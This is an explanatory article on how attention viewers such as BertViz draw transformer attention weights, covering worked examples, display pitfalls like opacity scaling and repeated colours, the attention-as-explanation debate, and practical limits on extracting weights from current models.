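# How BertViz, exBERT and other attention viewers are designed, and how their displays shape what analysts conclude

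## Attention weights and what a viewer must decide

An attention viewer is a program that draws the attention weights inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of information one piece of a text draws from another. A viewer shows the weights as lines, coloured squares or shaded words. Researchers have made such pictures since Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They included example plots in an appendix and remarked that many of the units they inspected seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence.

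The main viewer discussed here is BertViz, which Vig (2019) presented for the language models BERT and GPT-2 in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Other researchers built exBERT, which adds a search over a collection of texts. More recently, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) described in *HeadVis* a viewer that the AI company Anthropic uses on its Claude models. All of these tools start from the same kind of numbers but handle them differently before displaying them, and those differences can change what an analyst concludes about a model.

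### From tokens to a table of weights

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Cat" is usually one token, while the Claude model that Luger and colleagues studied splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". Many models also add special tokens, such as BERT's [CLS] at the start of a text and [SEP] at the end. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates it in a stack of layers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) divides each layer's main work into two kinds by where the information goes. One part of the layer processes each position by itself, and attention moves information between positions. Attention viewers draw only the attention part.

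Several attention heads share that work in each layer, side by side. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys together set the weights, and values carry the content that moves. In the original transformer each layer had 8 heads, and each head reduced a vector of 512 numbers to queries, keys and values of 64 numbers apiece. The whole computation of one head fits on a line:

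A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

Q, K and V are tables of the query, key and value vectors, with one row per token, and d is the length of a query vector. A is the attention pattern, which has a row for every attending token and a column for every attended token.

This example computes one row of attention weights for "The cat sat", the start of the BertViz documentation's sample sentence "The cat sat on the mat". In an invented head with d = 4, the query of "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys are (0, 3, 0, 0) for "The", (1, 0, 1, 1) for "cat" and (0, 1, 1, 1) for "sat". Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding the products gives scores of 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 = 2 leaves 0, 2 and 1. The softmax raises e to each of these, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total of 11.11. The row for "sat" is therefore 0.09 for "The", 0.67 for "cat"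 and 0.24 for "sat".

If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output for "sat" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 0.91). How much each token contributes to the output therefore depends on both its attention weight and the size of its value vector.

The row sums to 1 because the softmax divides every entry by the row's total. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scaled scores of 10, 12 and 11 would have produced the same row. A weight of 0.67 on "cat" therefore means that "cat" matched the query better than the other two tokens did, but not that it matched well. The weights sum to 1 even when no token matches the query well, which a plot can easily hide.

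The division by √d also affects how plots look. Vaswani and colleagues added it because scores tend to grow with the vectors' number of dimensions, d, and large scores push the softmax towards putting all the weight on one token. Without the division, the weights in the row above would be 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12.

Nothing in the formula divides by a column's total. A column collects whatever separate rows happened to give to one token, and the result can be any number from 0 up to the number of tokens. Suppose that the scaled scores of "cat" are 0 for "The" and 1 for itself. The pattern for the three words is then:

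| Attending token | The | cat | sat | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| sat | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 3 |

The upper right contains zeros because this invented head belongs to a model that reads from left to right, as GPT-2 does. Such a model learns to predict the next token, so it must not draw on later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero and leaves a triangle. BERT has no such mask, and its patterns fill the whole square. Translation models also have rectangular patterns, where the queries come from the sentence the model is writing and the keys from the sentence it is translating.

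In a left-to-right model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so earlier tokens tend to have larger column sums, meaning they receive more attention in total. If a head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can reach in a six-token text, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45, and the last receives 0.17. A viewer that shaded tokens by the attention they receive would draw the first almost fifteen times as strongly as the last, even though the head has no preference between them.

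The table's labels can also mislead, because each word marks a position whose vector may hold information about more than that word. In the first layer, the vector at the position of "cat" holds little besides the word and its place in the text, but by the later layers other heads have moved information into it. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. On a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the position of that "a", and when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. In a plot that shows only tokens and weights, the link looks like noise, and an analyst cannot see what the earlier head wrote there.

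### Whether the weights explain a prediction

The darkest line in an attention plot is not necessarily the reason for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions, mainly using recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. One such network scored a film review at 0.01, almost certainly negative, with a high weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random moved it by a median of only 0.006. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had fitted these substitute weights to one text at a time and that no trained model had produced them. They therefore trained whole models to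 give the same predictions with different weights. This partly succeeded, but the new weights were less useful for classifying the text. A simple classifier that saw each word in isolation reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation largely depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches what the model did. In the BertViz documentation, Vig warns that visualising attention "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions" and refers readers who want one to other methods.

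The experiments on both sides used small networks with one attention layer, so they don't settle the matter for transformers. Jain and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, reviewed it together in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). They agreed that the answer varies with the dataset and the model, and cited work by Pruthi and colleagues that had found substitute weights for BERT as well. They considered attention no longer very useful for explaining single predictions, but still worth studying to understand how transformers work in general. Recent work increasingly calls for experiments. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that establishing a cause requires intervening in the model, not just looking at weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls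 the question contested, and notes that the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers, not models that generate text.

In an attention viewer, a line from "sat" to "cat" shows that a head took content from "cat" and in what share. To learn whether that content affected the answer, an analyst has to change the model and see what happens.

### How many patterns, and what to draw

Every head in every layer produces its own pattern for every text. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 patterns. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16, and Vig gives the resulting 384 patterns as a main reason why multi-head attention is hard to visualise. Newer models have more, as the layer and head counts in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* and in Jain and Wiegreffe's talk make clear:

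| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Patterns per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 24 | 672 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |

Jain and Wiegreffe put the last figure at about 160,000, but they count each token's row separately, for a text of 100 tokens. The number of weights grows even faster, because the number of entries in an unmasked pattern is the square of the text's length in tokens. "The cat sat on the mat" is eight tokens long in BERT, including [CLS] and [SEP], so BERT-base computes 144 × 64 = 9,216 weights for it. For 100 tokens it computes 1.44 million. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing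 the insides of language models.

A model's attention weights don't all fit legibly on one screen, so the designer of a viewer must first choose which heads to show. BertViz can display every head as a thumbnail or a chosen few from one layer at full size, and Vig added filters for layers because the tool slows down on long texts and large models. The choice of heads affects how much evidence a striking pattern provides. If one head in fifty looked meaningful on a given sentence by chance, an analyst who looked at all 144 heads of BERT-base would expect to find about three such heads. Readers can't allow for this when a figure shows only the best head.

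The builder can also combine heads, either by overlaying their lines in different colours or by averaging their weights into a single pattern. The model instead joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. No head computed the averaged pattern, but its rows still sum to 1, so on screen it is indistinguishable from the pattern of a real head.

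A viewer also needs a way to draw each weight, usually as the opacity of a line or the colour of a cell. How the weight looks then depends on the scale as well as its value. If opacity equals the weight, the 0.09 that "sat" gives to "The" is barely visible. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives each of them 0.01 and seems to do nothing, even though its weights add up to 1 like every other head's. If the viewer instead stretches the scale so that the largest weight gets full colour, the 0.67 on "cat" looks the same as a weight of 1.

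The designer must also decide where to put the tokens. Some viewers put them along two sides of a grid (a heatmap), and others put them in two columns joined by lines. A viewer can also print the text once, as running prose, and shade the words. This layout is the easiest to read, but each word can have only one shade at a time, so the designer has to pick a single number per token, such as the weight it receives from one chosen word.

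Finally, a viewer can show a head on one text or gather its behaviour over many. Viewing a single text is quick, and the analyst can choose one that suits the question, but that choice can hide what else the head does. Luger and colleagues report that what a head does across a broad range of texts rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Earlier work had already found that one of the heads they examined measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of texts, the same head also linked the two halves of split words, and linked "776" back to "1" in the year 1776. A plot of one text with line breaks but no years or long words would not have shown either behaviour.

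## How Tensor2Tensor and BertViz's head view draw attention as lines

BertViz is based on a plot that Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, created in 2017 for Tensor2Tensor, a Google software library for training neural networks. At the time, the transformer was still mainly a translation model. The plot shows a text in two columns and draws lines between the tokens in one column and those in the other. It overlays the lines for all the heads in a layer, using a different colour for each head. According to Vig's *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), an early description of BertViz, Jones's plot first appeared in the transformer paper.

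The figures in the appendix of "Attention Is All You Need" all come from one layer, the fifth of the six that process the source sentence. One shows only the attention from the word "making", which several heads link to "more difficult", the words that complete the phrase later in the sentence. Another shows the attention from "its" in heads 5 and 6, which seem to pick out what the word refers to. The last compares two heads whose lines appear to follow the structure of the sentence. Six layers of eight heads produce 48 patterns for the source sentence, and Vaswani and colleagues don't explain in the captions how they chose among them. Every panel isolates a single word or head. The view that opens in the tool is much busier because it draws eight heads at once for every word.

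### From a weight to a line

Several programs are derived from Jones's drawing code. One of them, *babi_attention.js*, is a 363-line script that takes one table of weights per head. It prints the two columns of tokens with a 150-pixel gap between them. Then, for each head in order, it adds a straight line between every token on the left and every token on the right.

All the lines are two pixels wide. Their colour identifies the head, and their opacity depends on the weight. The script draws a line even for a weight of zero, with an opacity of zero. A layer of eight heads therefore needs 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 lines for a text of eight tokens, and a layer of 12 heads needs 120,000 lines for a text of 100 tokens. This helps to explain why viewers of this kind slow down on long texts.

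The rule for opacity is short:

opacity = attention weight ÷ number of active heads

A row of coloured squares above the text, one for each head, controls which heads are active. All heads are active at the start. Clicking a square turns its head off or on. Double-clicking a square leaves only its head active, and double-clicking it again brings back the others. The script does not let users turn off the last active head. With no heads active, the rule would divide by zero.

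BertViz, which also descends from Jones's code, divides by the number of active heads too, so both programs probably inherited the rule from him. Its effect is that an analyst can't read a weight from a line without knowing how many heads are switched on. In the worked example for "The cat sat", the token "sat" gave "cat" a weight of 0.67. The same weight can produce any of these lines:

| Active heads | Opacity of a line with weight 0.67 |
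|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.06 |

Turning heads off makes the lines of the remaining heads darker, although nothing in the model has changed. An analyst who turns heads off one by one to find the source of a faint link will see its line darken, and could easily mistake this for a finding.

### When eight heads share one line

The lines of different heads for the same pair of tokens have the same end points, so they lie exactly on top of each other. A line with opacity a lets through a share 1 − a of whatever lies beneath it. For a stack of lines, the shares that pass through multiply, and the opacity of the whole stack is

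1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

Suppose that eight heads are active and one of them gives all the attention of "sat" to "cat", while the others give "cat" nothing. The one visible line has an opacity of 1/8, or 0.125. If instead each of the eight heads gives "cat" a weight of 0.125, each line has an opacity of 0.125/8 = 1/64. The stacked lines then have an opacity of 1 − (63/64)⁸, or about 0.118, which nobody could reliably tell from 0.125 by eye.

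In the first case, everything the one head passes on to "sat" comes from "cat". In the second, the heads may not favour "cat" at all, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over a text of eight tokens gives each token 0.125. The single head leaves a pale trace of its own colour, while the eight colours mix to a pale greyish brown, but the difference is subtle at an opacity of about an eighth on a white background.

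A few more cases show how the strength of a stacked line relates to the weights behind it:

| Weights that eight heads give to the pair | Average weight | Opacity of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| One gives 1, seven give 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| All give 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Four give 1, four give 0 | 0.5 | 0.414 |
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.403 |
| All give 1 | 1 | 0.656 |

The opacity roughly follows the average weight of the heads, so the overlay visually approximates the numerical averaging that other tools do. Even if all eight heads put their full weight on the same token, the line is only about two-thirds opaque.

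The division does keep the overview from saturating, though it also makes a single decisive head faint. Without it, eight heads with weights of 0.5 would stack to an opacity of 0.996, and much of the plot would turn into solid bars.

The other connections in the display often help an analyst tell the cases apart. Eight heads that spread their attention evenly over eight tokens draw 64 equally faint connections, whereas a head with one target per token draws only eight. If seven heads are even and the eighth gives its full weight to "cat", the connection from "sat" to "cat" has an opacity of 0.216, visibly darker than the other connections from "sat" at 0.104. The cases are harder to tell apart when several heads each have their own targets, because all the lines are faint and compete for the analyst's attention.

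Drawing order has a smaller effect on colour. The script draws head 0 first and the last head on top. When all eight heads give a pair their full weight, each line has an opacity of 0.125, and the seven lines drawn over head 0's line reduce its contribution to the final colour to (7/8)⁷ ≈ 0.39 times that of the top head. A mixed line is therefore closer to the colours of the higher-numbered heads, although head numbers have no meaning in the model. The effect is slight when the weights are low. At a weight of 0.125 per head, the bottom line still contributes 0.90 times as much as the top one.

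### What hovering reveals

Hovering over a token in *babi_attention.js* hides the overview and redraws only that token's lines, at the undivided weight. The script also colours the tokens in the opposite column by splitting the box around each one into vertical strips, one per active head, with each strip's opacity equal to that head's weight.

This separates the two cases that look alike in the overview. The single strongly attending head produces a solid line and one solid strip. The eight weakly attending heads produce overlapping lines with a combined opacity of 0.656, which still looks fairly strong, but each of their eight strips has an opacity of only 0.125. The strips are better evidence than the lines because they sit side by side instead of overlapping.

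In BertViz, by contrast, hovering over a token hides the other tokens' lines but leaves its own lines at their divided opacity, and only the strips show the full weight. With eight active heads, the hovered token's lines still have opacities of 0.125 and 0.118 in the two cases. Analysts using BertViz should therefore read the weights from the strips and use the lines to find the strips.

The meaning of the shading also depends on which column the mouse is over. BertViz puts attending tokens on the left and attended tokens on the right. In the earlier three-word table, hovering over "sat" on the left shades "The", "cat" and "sat" on the right by 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to 1. Hovering over "cat" on the right shades the same words on the left by 0, 0.73 and 0.67, which sum to 1.40. These second values come from a column of the table and show how much attention "cat" receives from each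 word. Many dark strips on the left can therefore mean that a token receives attention from many places, but they aren't shares of the attention it gives out.

### Ten colours for twelve heads

The original transformer had eight heads per layer, so Jones's plot needed eight colours. *babi_attention.js* takes them from a standard palette of ten, and BertViz uses the same palette. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have 12 heads per layer, so the colours repeat after the tenth. Heads 0 and 10 are both blue, and heads 1 and 11 are both orange. In BERT-large, which has 16 heads per layer, six colours each stand for two heads. In a layer with 32 heads, every colour stands for at least three.

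In a 12-head layer with all heads active, a faint blue line can have several causes. Head 0 may have given the pair a weight of 1, which draws a line with an opacity of 0.083. Head 10 may have given it the same weight, which draws an identical line. Or both heads may have given it 0.5, for a stacked opacity of 0.082. An analyst can't tell from the line's colour and strength which of these happened.

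An analyst can tell apart two heads that share a colour, such as heads 0 and 10, in two ways. The squares above the text are in head order, so the analyst can turn off head 10 and see whether the line disappears. The strips are in the same order, with head 0 first and head 10 eleventh, but they are narrow. BertViz makes each token's box 110 pixels wide, which leaves about nine pixels per strip when 12 heads are active. Neither method works on a published screenshot of the full overlay, and a caption that identifies a head only by its colour may fit two heads.

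### What BertViz changed

Jones's plot showed attention in a translation model, which has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. The analyst could view attention within either sentence or from one to the other. As Vig explains in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, BertViz's head view follows this design closely but adapts it to BERT, which has only an encoder, and GPT-2, which has only a decoder.

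Both columns then contain the same text. The two models are easy to tell apart in the plot because GPT-2's mask makes its lines run level or upwards from left to right, while BERT's lines can also run downwards. Later versions of BertViz also accept models with both an encoder and a decoder, and the documentation shows one that translates "She sees the small elephant" into German. A menu switches between the encoder's attention, the decoder's attention and the attention between them.

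Some patterns are easy to see in this display. Vig shows a GPT-2 head in which each word attends to the word before it, which produces parallel lines. Another head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the earlier words, apart from the first, and appears as a fan of faint lines. An analyst can check the first pattern without the picture by counting how often a token's largest weight goes to the token before it. Vig also lists heads that pick out names, matching quotation marks or brackets, and pairs of subjects and verbs. Those descriptions depend much more on the choice of text, since a sentence without brackets can't show whether a head matches them.

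BERT can take two sentences as one input, for example to judge whether they mean the same thing. BertViz therefore has a filter with five settings: all attention, attention within the first sentence, attention within the second, attention from the first to the second, and attention from the second to the first. The analyst has to supply the position where the second sentence begins, because the rule for finding it varies between models.

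The filter shows only the chosen block of the attention table and leaves its weights unchanged. Suppose "rabbit" gives 0.9 of its attention to its own sentence and 0.1 to "turtle". When the filter is set to attention from the first sentence to the second, it shows a line from "rabbit" to "turtle" with weight 0.1. The line doesn't get darker, which is sensible, but the other 0.9 disappears from the screen, leaving only the weak link between the sentences visible. To judge how much that link matters, the analyst has to switch back to all attention.

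By default, BertViz opens with the first layer and all its heads, but it can also open with a chosen layer and chosen heads. The documentation gives the example of layer 2 with heads 3 and 5, where the other heads can still be turned on with a click. In a 12-head layer, this preset also makes the lines stronger, because BertViz divides each weight by 2 instead of 12. A weight of 0.67 is initially drawn at an opacity of 0.34 instead of 0.06. Someone who receives a notebook with this preset from a colleague sees lines six times as strong as in the default view, and has no record of which other heads the colleague looked at and passed over.

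### The doctor and the nurse

Vig's main example for the head view concerns gender bias in GPT-2 small. He prompted the model with "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". In the continuation for "She", she wasn't sure what the other person was talking about, which suggests that "She" is the nurse. In the continuation for "He", he asked her whether she had ever had a heart attack, which suggests that "He" is the doctor. Vig then displayed a head whose pattern resembled coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun stands for. In that head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", and "He" attended more to "doctor".

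In the early description, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig concluded that the model "is heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words". The version he published a few months later, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, omits this sentence and presents the head as a source of potential bias, wording that the evidence supports better.

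The comparison does establish something. The two prompts are identical up to the pronoun, and GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vectors at "doctor" and "nurse" are the same in both runs, and so are their keys. In any one head, the ratio between the two weights that a pronoun gives is

weight on "nurse" ÷ weight on "doctor" = e^((q·k_nurse − q·k_doctor)/√d)

where q is the pronoun's query and the two k's are the nouns' keys. Only q differs between the runs. If the head favours "nurse" in one and "doctor" in the other, the pronoun's query must have caused the switch. A head that always picked the nearer noun, or always the subject of the sentence, would not behave like this.

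It's harder to show that the head responds to a link between gender and occupation. In both prompts the doctor comes first and asks, and the nurse comes second and is the one who has to answer. A head that linked "He" to the first person and "She" to the second would produce the same two plots, whatever their jobs. Swapping the nouns would tell these explanations apart:

| Text before the pronoun | Pronoun | If the head links gender with jobs | If it links gender with position |
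|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor asked the nurse a question. | She | nurse | nurse |
| The doctor asked the nurse a question. | He | doctor | doctor |
| The nurse asked the doctor a question. | She | nurse | doctor |
| The nurse asked the doctor a question. | He | doctor | nurse |

Vig's example covers only the first two rows, where the predictions agree. Even all four rows involve only one pair of occupations. Testing a claim about gender in general would require other jobs, and pairs of nouns with no strong gender association, for which the preference should shrink.

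The choice of head weakens the evidence further. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If each attended more to one of the two nouns at random in each sentence, a quarter of them, or 36, would link "She" to "nurse" and "He" to "doctor" by chance. Real heads are less random. Many would probably attend more to the same noun in both sentences, since the keys don't change, and Vig selected a head that already looked as if it resolved pronouns. Still, two sentences are a weak test for a head picked from so many. With twelve different sentences, the expected number of heads that would link the pronoun to the predicted noun every time falls to 0.04 under the same random assumption.

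Looking at more sentences would also show what else the head does. A head that follows gender in sentences about doctors and nurses may also do something else, such as link any pronoun to a recent person, just as the line-width head also links split words.

The two continuations are also limited as evidence because Vig had the model choose the most likely token at every step. Each prompt therefore yields one text, which doesn't show how close the alternatives were. The output would be the same whether the model gave 51% to a word that implied the nurse and 49% to one that implied the doctor, or 99% and 1%. Comparing these probabilities across many prompts would measure the bias directly, without any attention plot.

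The plot also doesn't show whether the head influenced the continuation. The other 143 heads processed the prompt too, and any of them could have carried the information the model used to decide who "She" was. An analyst could test the head's influence by running the "She" prompt with the attention weights the head computed for the "He" prompt, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to treat "She" as the doctor. If the probabilities stayed the same, the head would reflect the association between gender and occupation without being responsible for the model's choice. Vig hoped to let users modify attention inside the tool, but the documentation of BertViz 1.4.1 describes no such control, so the analyst has to run this experiment outside the viewer.

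## BertViz's model view and neuron view

BertViz's head view shows one layer at a time, so an analyst has to know which layer to open. The model view shows every head in every layer as a small picture, and the neuron view shows the numbers a single head uses to compute its attention weights.

### Every head on one screen

The model view is a grid in which each row is a layer and each column is a head. Each cell contains a thumbnail of one head's attention pattern, with lines between two token columns as in the head view but without the token text. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it and shows the text. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig traces the design to the "small multiples" of Edward Tufte, a writer on information graphics. These are series of small pictures in the same format, which viewers can compare at a glance.

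The rows in the model view have a natural order, because each layer works on the output of the one before, but the order of the columns is arbitrary. Head 3 in one layer has no special connection with head 3 in the next, so a run of similar thumbnails down a column is a coincidence.

Without words, an analyst has only shapes to go on. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, describe three of them in GPT-2 small, and Vig describes a fourth in BERT:

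| Shape of the thumbnail | What the head does | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Level stripes | Each token attends to itself | Several heads in GPT-2's layer 0 |
| Triangle | All tokens attend to the first token | GPT-2 |
| A few sharp lines | The head links particular pairs of tokens | GPT-2's deeper layers |
| Cross-hatch | Each sentence attends to the other | BERT's layer 3, head 0 |

Vig found the cross-hatch by giving BERT a pair of sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". BertViz lists the first sentence above the second in both columns, so the lines for attention from the first sentence to the second slope down, the lines for attention from the second to the first slope up, and the two bundles cross in the middle. A head that attends only within each sentence produces two separate bundles instead, which makes the heads that connect the sentences easy to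 pick out. Vig suggests using these connecting heads to study paraphrase detection, the task of judging whether two texts mean the same, because they may show which words the model treats as similar.

The cross-hatch alone doesn't show that a head matches similar words, because a head that attends to whatever is seven tokens away would produce the same shape. In Vig's sentence pair, every word in the first sentence has its counterpart exactly seven tokens later. Counting [CLS] as token 0, "cat" is token 2 and token 9, "sat" is token 3 and "lay" is token 10. Changing the second sentence to "on the rug the cat lay" would distinguish the two kinds of head. A head that matches words by meaning would link the first "cat" to the second, now token 12, while a head that attends seven tokens away would still link it to token 9, now "the".

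### What a thumbnail leaves out

Strong weights dominate a thumbnail, and in GPT-2 most of them go to the first token. Vig and Belinkov found that, in sentences from Wikipedia, an average of 57% of attention went to the first token, and over 97% did for some heads. They concluded that tokens attend to it by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant to the head, and they excluded this attention from their statistics. It is harder to ignore in the model view, where two heads that each give 0.97 of their attention to the first token both appear as triangles, even if one puts the remaining 0.03 on verbs and the other on commas.

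The shapes can also help analysts avoid misreading a statistic. Vig and Belinkov calculated how much of each head's attention connects grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Head 11 in layer 4 scored highest, at 42%. But this head mainly attends to the previous token, and 42% of neighbouring tokens in their texts were grammatically related anyway. An analyst can see at once from its parallel lines that position explains the score more simply than grammar does.

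A thumbnail shows only one text, however, so an analyst can't tell from it whether the shape is permanent. Vig and Belinkov therefore also measured how much each head's weights vary between texts:

variability = Σ|α − ᾱ| ÷ 2Σα

Here α is the weight between two positions in one text, ᾱ is the average weight between the same two positions over all texts, and the sums cover all texts and pairs of positions. A head that always gives its full weight to the previous token scores 0. A head that gives its full weight to the previous token in half of the texts, and to the token before that in the other half, would have an average weight of 0.5 for each and score 0.5. Head 11 in layer 4 scored 0.004, the lowest in the model, so its parallel lines hardly depend on the text.

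Published model views may also be incomplete. The BERT grid in Vig's paper shows layers 0 to 3 and heads 0 to 5, which is 24 of the model's 144 heads, and the GPT-2 grid in Vig and Belinkov's paper shows 36 of 144. Both captions mention the omission, but readers can't tell from such a figure how common an attention pattern is in the whole model.

The grid sometimes reveals a problem with the model file. In *Any plan on upadating the code for LLaMA models* (2024), a discussion that iBibek started on BertViz's GitHub page, the user Bachstelze posted a model view of Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, and asked why all the heads looked the same. In every head, each token's attention was divided equally among the tokens it could attend to.

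The file's name, "vicuna-7b-delta-v1.1", suggests a possible explanation for the uniform grid. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences, or deltas, between their model's parameters and LLaMA's, and users had to add these to LLaMA's parameters before running the model. Queries and keys computed from the small deltas alone would be close to zero. The attention scores would then be almost equal, and the softmax would turn them into almost equal weights. The uniform grid therefore probably shows an incomplete model rather than a property of Vicuna.

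### The cost of storing every weight

The model view needs all the attention weights at once, and their number grows with the square of the text's length. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the size of Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version, has 1,024 patterns. For a text of 1,000 tokens it produces

32 × 32 × 1,000² = 1,024,000,000 weights

or about a billion. At two bytes per weight, a common format for large models, the memory needed is:

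| Tokens in the text | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.13 MB |
| 100 | 10.2 million | 20 MB |
| 1,000 | 1.02 billion | 2 GB |
| 10,000 | 102 billion | 205 GB |

In a left-to-right model almost half of these weights are zeros above the diagonal, but the ordinary table stores them too.

For short texts, a model's parameters take up far more memory than its attention weights. Bachstelze needed 30 GB to load and run Vicuna on one short instruction. Seven billion parameters at four bytes each account for 28 GB of that, while the attention weights for ten tokens would take less than half a megabyte.

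Drawing the attention weights often limits how long an input BertViz can display. According to its documentation, Vig designed the tool for shorter inputs. Some views fail on long texts in Colab, Google's online notebook service, because the session disconnects. The documentation doesn't give a maximum length.

Users can reduce the load by restricting the model view and the head view to certain layers with `include_layers`, and the model view to certain heads with `include_heads`. Displaying only layers 5 and 6 of the 32-layer model would cut the number of weights from a billion to 64 million. Bachstelze recommended saving a single layer to a file when the browser can't display all the layers.

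These filters reduce the load on the browser but not on the model. In the documentation's sample code, the model computes and returns the attention weights of every layer before BertViz filters them. An analyst who runs out of memory while the model is running has to shorten the text or collect the weights one layer at a time.

### Getting weights out of current models

Many current models never store the table of attention weights. Most BertViz users load their models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its documentation page *Attention backends* explains that basic attention code writes the full table to memory, which slows the model down. Faster versions, such as FlashAttention, avoid this by splitting the computation into small blocks.

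The row for "sat" in "The cat sat" shows how a program can compute a head's output without storing its weights. The exponentials of the scaled scores were 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A program can process the words one by one and keep only two running totals:

| After reading | Sum of exponentials | Sum of exponentials × values |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | (1, 0) |
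| cat | 8.39 | (1, 7.39) |
| sat | 11.11 | (3.72, 10.11) |

Dividing the last vector by 11.11 gives (0.33, 0.91), the same output as before. The program never held the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 in memory together, so there is no set of weights to pass to a viewer. Real implementations process tokens in blocks and include extra steps to limit rounding errors, but they use the same idea.

The library defaults to one of these faster versions, SDPA (scaled dot product attention). Hugging Face's instructions for writing new attention code treat the weights as an optional output. In *Extracting attention maps*, roeehendel reported that a model with SDPA attention didn't support requests for the weights. A user of the speech recognition model Whisper described the same problem with SDPA and FlashAttention in *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*. Depending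 on the model and the library version, a request for weights may stop the program with an error, make it fall back to slower code, or return nothing.

Users of BertViz should therefore use two settings when they load a model: `output_attentions=True` to request the attention weights, and `attn_implementation="eager"` to select the basic code that stores them. BertViz's sample code sets only the first. It then treats the last item in the model's output as the attention weights, which is wrong if the model didn't return any. Users can quickly check that this item has one table per layer and that every row sums to 1.

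The eager code performs the same computation as the fast code, so its attention weights describe the model as people normally run it, apart from small rounding differences. However, it brings back the memory use shown in the table above.

### From query and key to weight

The neuron view shows how a single attention head computes its weights. The analyst selects an attending token on the left, and BertViz lays out the computation for that token from left to right. A "neuron" here is one of the numbers in a query or key vector. Each of these vectors has 64 numbers in BERT-base and GPT-2 small, and BertViz draws it as a strip of coloured cells, one cell per number. Blue means positive, orange means negative, and stronger colour means a larger absolute value.

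A head with only two neurons is enough to show how the columns work. Suppose that the selected token has the query q = (2, 1), and that it can attend to token A with the key (3, 0) or token B with the key (3, 2). The view has five columns:

1. *Query* shows the selected token's query vector, (2, 1).
2. *Key* shows the key vector of each attended token, (3, 0) and (3, 2).
3. *q × k* shows the query and key multiplied number by number: (6, 0) for A and (6, 2) for B.
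4. *q · k* shows the sum of these products, which is 6 for A and 8 for B.
5. *Softmax* shows the final weights. The model divides the sums by √2, because the vectors have two numbers, and gets 4.24 and 5.66. The softmax turns these into 0.20 for A and 0.80 for B.

In a real head with 64 neurons, the model divides the sum by √64 = 8. The view's main addition is the third column, which shows the separate products. The model uses only their sum, but the products show how much each neuron adds to it. According to Vig, the neuron view shows how a model forms the learned patterns that the other views display.

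### Why the strongest colour may not matter

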